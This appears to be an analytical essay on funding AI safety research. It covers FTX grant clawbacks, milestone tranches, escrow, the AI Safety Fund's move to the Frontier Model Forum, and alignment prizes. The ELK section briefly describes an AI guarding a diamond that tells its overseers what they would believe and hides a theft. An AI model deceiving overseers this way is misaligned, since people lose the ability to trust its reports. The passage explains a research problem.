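This kind of clawback has little to do with how the grantee behaved. A researcher who spent the grant on the promised experiments could face the same claim as one who spent it on a holiday. The honest researcher might also be in a worse position than someone who did no work and still had the money to return.

### The whole grant or half of it

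Suppose a grantee with no other money has a year-long project costing $200,000. The funder collapses after six months, when the grantee has spent $100,000. If the funder paid everything at the start, the grantee still has $100,000. If it paid in two tranches, the grantee has nothing left and the second tranche never comes. The table shows what each grantee would have after settling with the estate.

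| Share of the payments the estate reclaims | Whole grant paid at the start | Only the first tranche paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $0 |
| Half | $0 | −$50,000 |
| All | −$100,000 | −$100,000 |

A grantee paid in full is better off than one paid by milestone unless the estate reclaims everything, in which case both end up equally short. But the remaining $100,000 is useful only if the grantee is willing to spend it. A cautious grantee would leave it in the bank until the estate decided whether to reclaim it, and the research would stop anyway.

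The FTX estate had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, to file claims against grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that recipients should be safe after that date if the estate hadn't filed a complaint against them and they hadn't signed an agreement to extend the deadline. A demand letter alone did not extend it.

The risk of collapse is more a reason to worry about the grantee's finances than a reason to give up on tranches as an incentive. In the earlier two-stage example, a 10% chance that the funder collapses before the second payment raises the reward needed for honest work under tranches from $55,600 to about $61,700, still well below the $88,900 needed with a single upfront payment. But a grantee with rent to pay may reasonably care more about a 10% chance of losing half the grant than about the funder's diversion problem.

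### What the estate recovered

The estate's lawyers contacted more than 300 non-profits that had together received over $200 million from FTX and its affiliates, a total that covers much more than AI safety. The FTX Examiner reports that by early 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 of them without suing. The lawyers worked down from the largest donations and concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it recovered.

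Small grantees could not be sure they were in that group. Molly, writing for Open Philanthropy's legal team in *FTX Examiner Report*, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters, and didn't know what cutoff the lawyers used. By June 2022, the Future Fund had made 119 grants of under $50,000, totaling about $2 million and averaging roughly $17,000. If a lawyer charges $1,000 an hour, 17 hours of work would cost as much as the average grant. But a letter costs far less than a lawsuit and could still frighten a researcher into hiring a lawyer.

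The larger recipients fared differently. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related projects, paid the estate $26.8 million, as much as its British and American branches had received from FTX in 2022. A commenter on Oliver Habryka's forum thread, *habryka's quick takes*, thought the American branch had probably concluded it had no viable defence for the payments it received that year.

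The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports research on risks to human survival, also returned all its FTX funding, as it announced in *BERI returns all FTX funds*. In October 2023 the FTX estate asked a court for information about $6.5 million given to the Center for AI Safety, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The request was not a finding of wrongdoing by the center.

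Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs, maintains the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss alignment, and used to run shared offices. By its own account, it received around $4 million in grants from FTX during 2022 and had spent almost all of it before the collapse on the work FTX wanted to support. It later offered the estate most of its reserves, about $700,000, or 17.5% of the grants. The estate refused without making a counter-offer.

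On 13 May 2024 the estate sued Lightcone and its parent organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, to recover the money as a fraudulent transfer. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the two sides agreed in June to give the defendants more time to respond, and the court had not ruled by early July.

A milestone would not have protected Lightcone from this suit. Lightcone might have met every condition FTX set and still owed the money, because the dispute was about whether FTX had been entitled to give it away. Recovery by creditors therefore does nothing to discourage diversion. It adds a risk that the grantee can reduce only by leaving grant money unspent, even though the funder meant it to be spent.

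### What funders and grantees did afterwards

Open Philanthropy's lawyers prepared guidance for affected charities, but its grantmakers were less willing to pay for settlements. Lightcone says it asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave a grant without saying whether it was for a settlement, and the amount barely covered what Lightcone already owed.

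Declining was defensible, since money for a settlement goes to former FTX customers rather than to safety research. But it left Lightcone exposed, and a donor who wanted to support its future work had to consider that the donation might go to creditors. Effective Ventures saw the same problem. While its American settlement was awaiting court approval, a representative wrote in Habryka's thread, partly to prevent misunderstandings from disrupting fundraising. The representative assured readers that the settlement money was already secured and that, apart from FTX's own grants, no donation made for a specific project would go towards it.

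It is less clear how many of the unpaid AI safety grants other funders took over. A new funder would have had to judge each project on its merits, and some of the Future Fund's choices were unusual. The fund thought it wouldn't otherwise have known about most of the opportunities its regrantors funded, so other funders may not have known about them either.

Grantees' documented responses were mostly legal. They hired lawyers, negotiated, returned money or defended themselves. While Lightcone spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, it ignored some of the estate's messages on the advice of nearly every lawyer it interviewed. Habryka later thought this had been a mistake. Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023 and remained in debt until around the third quarter of that year.

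There is little public evidence that the FTX collapse led grantees to hold larger reserves, look for more funders or plan shorter projects, though it would make sense for them to have done so. FAR.AI had five main supporters in 2025, which would protect it against a similar collapse, but a growing organisation might seek several funders anyway. An individual researcher can't easily do any of this. Reserves have to come from money that the grant doesn't require them to spend, and a shorter project means applying for the next grant sooner.

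### The AI Safety Fund changes hands

The AI Safety Fund lost its administrator but kept its money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed it, along with Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn and two family foundations. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, ran it independently of its backers. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund began with researchers it had invited to develop ways of testing advanced models, and that it paid only for research on models already deployed.

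In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum, which the four companies had founded, took over management of the fund. The Forum said the remaining money would go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent obstacles to progress in safety and security.

The AI Safety Fund's existing grantees seem to have fared much better than the Future Fund's. When the Forum described the change, it said that 11 new grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals under calls issued before Meridian's announcement, "have received" more than $5 million, about $460,000 each. That wording suggests that this second group was paid, though funders often use "received" for awards they will pay later. The Forum gave no comparable figure for the first group. The change of administrator caused no known default, and no grantee appears to have complained publicly of a missed payment, though researchers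 who hope for another grant have a reason to keep quiet.

Independence is a harder question because the fund exists partly to pay for independent tests of the companies' own products. Meridian, an outside body, used to manage the money, but the companies' joint body now does. One of the 11 grantees is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, and another is studying how well language models resist attack. Either project could produce results that embarrass a company that supports the fund, and a researcher who wants more funding might soften them.

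There is no public evidence that the Forum has rejected a project or changed a result to protect a member. But when it announced the takeover, it did not explain who would choose future projects or whether employees of member companies would take part. The philanthropic backers could reasonably have asked, since part of the money was theirs.

The narrower scope should make milestones easier to check, and the Forum's members know the models well enough to spot superficial work. But whoever sets a narrow scope also decides which questions to leave out. An outside panel could choose the topics while company engineers gave only technical advice, so that they contributed their expertise but couldn't steer the research away from awkward subjects.

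### Making the promise believable

A funder can take several steps to reassure a grantee waiting for a second tranche. These steps protect against different dangers, and some make it harder to stop funding after a missed milestone.

| Device | If the funder changes its mind | If the funder runs out of money | If creditors reclaim past payments | After a missed milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A third party holds later tranches | Strong protection | Strong, if the funder can't withdraw the money | Little protection | Funder can still withhold the money |
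| Full payment at signing | Strong protection | Strong protection | Little protection | Funder has nothing left to withhold |
| Several co-funders | Partial protection | Partial, if their money comes from different places | Partial, since only one funder's money is at risk | Threat is weaker if the others keep paying |
| Written wind-down terms | Protects against a disorderly closure | Little protection | No protection | Funder can still withhold the money |

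Holding the second tranche in escrow is the only one of the four options that strengthens the funder's promise to continue without weakening its threat to stop. The grantee can see that the money exists, and the funder gets it back if the grantee misses the milestone. The funder loses the use of the money in the meantime and has to pay somebody to hold it, which is easier to justify for $500,000 than for $20,000.

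Escrow also needs someone with the authority to release the money. FTX had put up a $1 million deposit for a property purchase by Lightcone. The sale went through a week before the bankruptcy and the deposit was due to go back to FTX, but the people who could have arranged its return had gone. By Lightcone's account, the money was still with the escrow company when the estate sued, and the estate included it in the claim. Similarly, if a grantee's reviewer resigned just before a milestone, there might be no one to release the payment.

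The agreement should therefore name a second reviewer and specify what happens if neither reviewer replies. It could adapt the fusion programme's 45-day rule for manufacturing requests, so that the grantee receives the money if nobody has judged the milestone within 45 days. This slightly weakens the threat to stop funding, because a careless grantee might be paid when a careless reviewer fails to respond, but it prevents a funder's collapse from freezing money that a grantee has earned.

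Paying everything at signing is simpler, and FTX grantees who were paid early were still better off than those who had only a promise. But neither early payment nor escrow helps much if the donor's money turns out to belong to somebody else. A researcher applying for $37,500 can't audit a cryptocurrency exchange, and FTX had its own accountants and auditors. A large recipient could at least ask whether the foundation holds its own money or depends on transfers from the donor's business.

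Co-funding spreads the risk. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of failing during a grant. A grantee with one funder has a 5% chance of losing all its support. With five funders that contribute equally and fail independently, it has a 23% chance of losing at least a fifth of its support, but only about a 0.1% chance of losing more than half. An organisation with a payroll is usually better off accepting more frequent small losses in return for a much lower chance of a disastrous one.

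The calculation fails if the funders all depend on the same source of wealth. The AI Safety Fund had eight named backers, but four were companies developing AI, and Tallinn is thought to be heavily exposed to the industry too. A crash in the value of AI companies could hurt five of the eight at once. A grantee relying on several funders for security has reason to check where each one's money comes from, and might prefer a government grant to a third donor with shares in AI companies.

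Written wind-down terms would have been most useful to the AI Safety Fund's grantees. The agreement could require a closing administrator to set aside money for existing commitments before anyone makes new grants, and to hand over the milestones and the evidence already submitted, so that a successor can't quietly apply a different standard. It could also bar the companies under study from choosing the successor alone. Such terms are easy to write while everyone expects the fund to last. They would have done little for the Future Fund's unpaid grantees, because the court decides who gets paid once a funder is bankrupt.

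## Alignment prizes: paying only for finished work

A prize removes the temptation to divert money or prolong a project, since nobody pays for the extra months. The researcher may never recover the cost of the work, though. AISI's grantees also spend their own money first, but they can reclaim the cost of a properly run experiment that fails.

Prizes prevent researchers from diverting grant money because they pay only for finished work. *Optimal Push, Pull, and Failure Funding for Global Health* (Ridley, Sun and Xu, 2025) describes a malaria vaccine programme run by the US government's aid agency. Researchers diverted grant money, prosecutors charged them with theft and conspiracy, and the project director later pleaded guilty to accepting kickbacks. With a prize, the researchers would have had no grant to divert, but they would also have had to pay for the vaccine research themselves.

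### Two contests in 2022

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, works on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a picture of it. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone. But if its developers rewarded answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to give whatever answer a person watching the video would believe. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system report the theft.

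The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* didn't require a full solution. ARC had published a list of counterexamples, imagined situations where known methods would fail. A method that handled all of them would win $5,000, even if ARC could then think of a new one that defeated it. A promising idea that ARC hadn't considered could win up to $50,000.

Entrants could email ARC an outline and, if ARC had time, find out whether their proposal was likely to qualify, which reduced the risk of wasted work. But if several people sent in similar ideas, ARC might raise the standard during the contest by publishing a counterexample that all later entries had to address.

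The second contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, so an exception may reveal a flaw in how developers train them. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the rules and results. Each entrant supplied at least 300 test questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and results from several sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI model.

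The organisers also ran the questions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which made it harder to win by picking questions that the public models happened to get wrong. Contractors checked the answer key, because anyone can make larger models look worse by marking right answers as wrong.

| | ELK prize | Inverse Scaling Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes offered | $5,000 to $50,000 each | Ten of $5,000, five of $20,000 and one of $100,000 |
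| Entries | 197 | 99 |
| Awards | 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions | 11 prizes |
| Largest award | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Total awarded | $274,000 | $55,000 |
| Average per entry | $1,390 | $560 |

The Alignment Research Center was surprised by how many proposals it received and how good they were. Several contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to it, but most explored approaches it had already considered. Mark Xu, a researcher there, said that about nine months of work on the problem had mostly ruled out a simple trick. He put the chance of a complete solution at perhaps one in three.

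ARC wanted new ideas, but it also wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute, and someone who independently reaches an idea that ARC already had has probably understood it. If ARC had wanted only new ideas, so much overlap would have been wasteful. If each of the 141 proposals that won nothing took 20 hours (an invented figure), entrants did 2,820 hours of unpaid work, or about a year and a half of one person's time.

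The Inverse Scaling organisers gave one more third prize than planned, but no second or grand prize. McKenzie and colleagues explain that many entries demonstrated inverse scaling but did not show convincingly that it would cause serious problems in practice. In *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*, the organisers still described the winning tasks as useful for understanding how language models work.

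They therefore awarded only 22% of the $250,000 they had advertised. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with a grant of $49,500. The organisers had described the prizes as maximums, so they broke no promise, but an entrant who divided $250,000 by 99 would have overestimated the average award more than fourfold. (The number of entries is itself uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues count 50 in the first round, while the organisers' earlier report, *Inverse Scaling Prize*, gives 43.)

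### When a grant beats a prize

Funders often can't tell how good an applicant is, which can make a prize more expensive than a grant. In an invented example, a project costs a team $100,000, and success would bring it $170,000 in later contracts. A team with a 50% chance of success would lose $15,000 on average, so it needs help to start. The funder could cover that average loss with either a $15,000 grant or a $30,000 prize.

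A second team has an 80% chance of success and would do the project even without funding, but the funder doesn't know this. Supporting this team costs the funder $15,000 with a grant and $24,000 on average with a prize. A prize large enough to attract a weaker team overpays strong teams because they win more often.

Rietzke and Chen (2019) prove in *Push or Pull?* that a grant with no prize is best for everyone when the funder can observe the researcher's effort but not their ability. When the funder knows the researcher's ability but can't observe effort, the best arrangement is a prize equal to the funder's whole gain from success, combined with an entry fee, which a charity is unlikely to charge.

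Funders usually know neither. In Rietzke and Chen's model, success takes both equipment, which the funder can verify, and effort, which it can't. The grant depends on buying the agreed equipment, so the researcher can't divert it. Effort then depends on the product

θ × ρ(x) × (v + π),

where θ is ability, ρ(x) is what equipment costing x contributes, v is the prize and π is what success is already worth to the researcher. A funder can double this product by doubling the reward, v + π, or by paying for enough equipment to double ρ(x). Both produce the same extra effort, but the equipment also raises the chance of success directly. The funder therefore pays for equipment until more of it is no longer worth the cost, and adds a prize only if it wants still more effort.

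A grant alone is best for a researcher of ability θ when

βθW < (1 + β)hπ.

Here β measures how strongly effort responds to rewards, and W is what success is worth to the funder. The factor h is larger when many researchers are more able than this one, since they would all profit from a prize aimed at this person. The funder should always offer the most able researchers a prize, while a grant may be enough for a less able researcher who already cares about the result. Many safety researchers probably have a high π, because they want to prevent harm or need a good record for their next application.

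The argument applies better to experiments than to theory. Computing power can make an experimenter's effort more productive, but an ELK proposal needs little equipment. A grant tied to equipment would therefore do little to encourage effort on ELK, so a prize was a more natural choice.

The model also assumes that the researcher has money. An earlier *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) finds that the funder should require the researcher to invest more than the grant provides. This discourages weaker researchers from overstating their ability in order to get a larger grant. But a strong researcher with no savings couldn't pay their share.

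### Paying only for failure

Ridley and colleagues propose the opposite of a prize, in which the funder repays part of the cost of testing a drug if the drug fails and pays nothing if it succeeds. In the earlier example, a promise of $30,000 on failure would be just enough to persuade the team with a 50% chance of success, and the stronger team would collect it only one time in five.

| What the funder offers | Average payment to the 50% team | Average payment to the 80% team | Result for a team that does the minimum and fails |
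|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 prize | $15,000 | $24,000 | Loses $40,000 |
| $15,000 grant | $15,000 | $15,000 | Loses $25,000 |
| $30,000 on failure | $15,000 | $6,000 | Loses $10,000 |

The last column assumes that even a token attempt costs $40,000. If a team could make one for $20,000, it would gain $10,000 by failing on purpose. The funder therefore has to keep the payment below the cost of a token attempt, so it must know that cost. Ridley and colleagues assume that experienced funders know what drug trials cost.

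Paying a firm if it fails works best when success is valuable enough to reward the firm but not to persuade it to start. Based on their model, they recommend this for tuberculosis drugs if testing costs less than $1 billion. The market for malaria drugs is too small, so they recommend a prize of about $2 billion with a smaller upfront payment. They advise against paying for both failure and success, because that amounts to a grant paid late.

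The closest match in safety research might be a start-up developing a monitor for AI agents, which companies would buy if it passed a demanding test. The funder and the start-up would have to agree in advance on what counts as passing, and the start-up would need enough money to finish the test before being paid. A theoretical project like ELK is a poor fit because a solution may have no buyers, and after nine months Xu still couldn't say whether the problem had a solution. A negative result can also save other researchers from repeating the work, so it would be odd to describe funding one as paying for "failure".

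### Who can enter, and what the judges notice

Prizes exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid. Even a short contest can put them off if its terms are uncertain. ARC initially said it might close the ELK contest early, and one commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* hesitated to start for fear that it would close after they had put in the time. ARC later announced a deadline of 15 February.

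On the other hand, a prize can reach people whom a grantmaker would reject or never hear about. Kim (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Prize ($100k grand prize) submissions are open!*, told linguists that they didn't need much experience with machine learning. One person who received an ELK award had been a member of the forum where ARC announced it for only about a month, and said the award made them want to try harder. AISI's rule that the lead applicant must have an employment contract would exclude many such people.

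This openness is most useful when an entry takes a few evenings. Few people can spend a year on a project for a chance at a prize without savings or an employer who pays them meanwhile.

Interest in a prize can also fade. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds. According to a short history on LessWrong, a discussion forum, the main obstacles were a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time.

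Judges can reward only what they recognise as good. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said it had made many "fuzzy judgment calls", had been slightly inconsistent between the two halves of its contest, and had no time to correct its mistakes. One entrant, whose proposal had earned an honourable mention, argued that the counterexample ARC seemed to have used against it didn't apply. An ARC researcher replied that the proposal belonged in a different category, then admitted misremembering it. A judging mistake can cost an entrant more than it would cost a grantee, because an entrant's whole payment may depend on one decision.

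The Inverse Scaling judges had measurements to rely on, but these could mislead them too. In one winning task, which tested logical reasoning, the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model could get full marks by always agreeing. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The judges also couldn't have known in 2022 which problems would last. Other researchers later tested the 11 winning tasks on PaLM, a family of larger Google models, and McKenzie and colleagues report that performance began to improve at the largest sizes on seven of them. But they point out that on three of the seven, the largest PaLM models still did worse than the small ones.

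A prize may also go to the wrong person. One recipient, commenting on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, estimated that he would have been half as likely to have his idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He asked ARC to give Viteri a quarter of the money, and believed it had done so. Few winners would volunteer that someone else had helped them, so people who help others in public may get less than they deserve.

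Entrants may also spend too much time polishing their submissions. Neither contest measured this, but both had rules that limited the benefit of polishing. ARC gave feedback on rough outlines, and the Inverse Scaling organisers returned reviews and test results after the first round so entrants could improve their work. Testing on private models also rewarded real effects over well-written arguments for them. The feedback and testing took organisers' time, so a prize doesn't necessarily save a funder much work.

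### A small grant first and a prize at the end

A funder could pay for the early work and offer a prize for completion. In the two-stage example near the start, each stage costs $50,000 and has a 60% chance of success, and a diverted dollar is worth 40 cents to the researcher. Suppose finishing is already worth $60,000 to the researcher.

| What the funder pays before completion | Prize needed | Most the researcher has to find | Funder's average cost |
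|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $162,200 | $100,000 | $58,400 |
| Stage 1 only | $78,900 | $50,000 | $78,400 |
| Both stages, in tranches | None | $0 | $80,000 |

The pure prize looks cheapest because the example leaves out interest and assumes that the researcher doesn't mind risking $100,000. The mixture costs about as much as tranches, but the funder has to judge only the finished work. It doesn't have to verify a milestone, because a researcher whose first stage has failed has no reason to spend their own $50,000 on the second.

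The researcher still has to find the $50,000. An investor might lend it if a third party already held the prize money. Ridley and colleagues describe an investor who funded a small drug company because the company expected a reward for getting a drug approved. Raising money this way would be harder for an individual, who would have a 60% chance of winning even after a successful first stage and probably nothing else to offer a lender.

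A funder could instead give more help to those who have less. Rietzke cites a model by Fu and co-authors in which a funder divides its budget between a prize and subsidies for two competitors. The more unequal the competitors are, the more the funder spends on subsidising the weaker one, because closer competition makes both work harder.

The evidence for mixed payments comes mostly from models like these. Rietzke finds that a grant and a prize can work well together when hidden effort is a serious problem. Ridley and colleagues recommend a prize with a smaller upfront payment for many tropical diseases. In their simulations, a single take-it-or-leave-it offer achieves at least 99% of the best possible result. But they say that global health funders rely almost entirely on upfront support, so there is little experience to compare with the predictions.

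ARIA nearly tried a mixture of grants and prizes in AI safety when it paid teams to prepare for its £18 million award, but it cancelled the award before anyone could win it. No safety funder appears to have compared grants, prizes and mixtures on similar projects. A contest could compare a prize alone with a mixture by shortlisting 100 entrants and giving a random half of them a $5,000 advance. The advances would cost $250,000, less than ARC awarded in its contest, and the comparison could detect a large effect, such as a rise from 40% to 70% in the share of entrants who finish.
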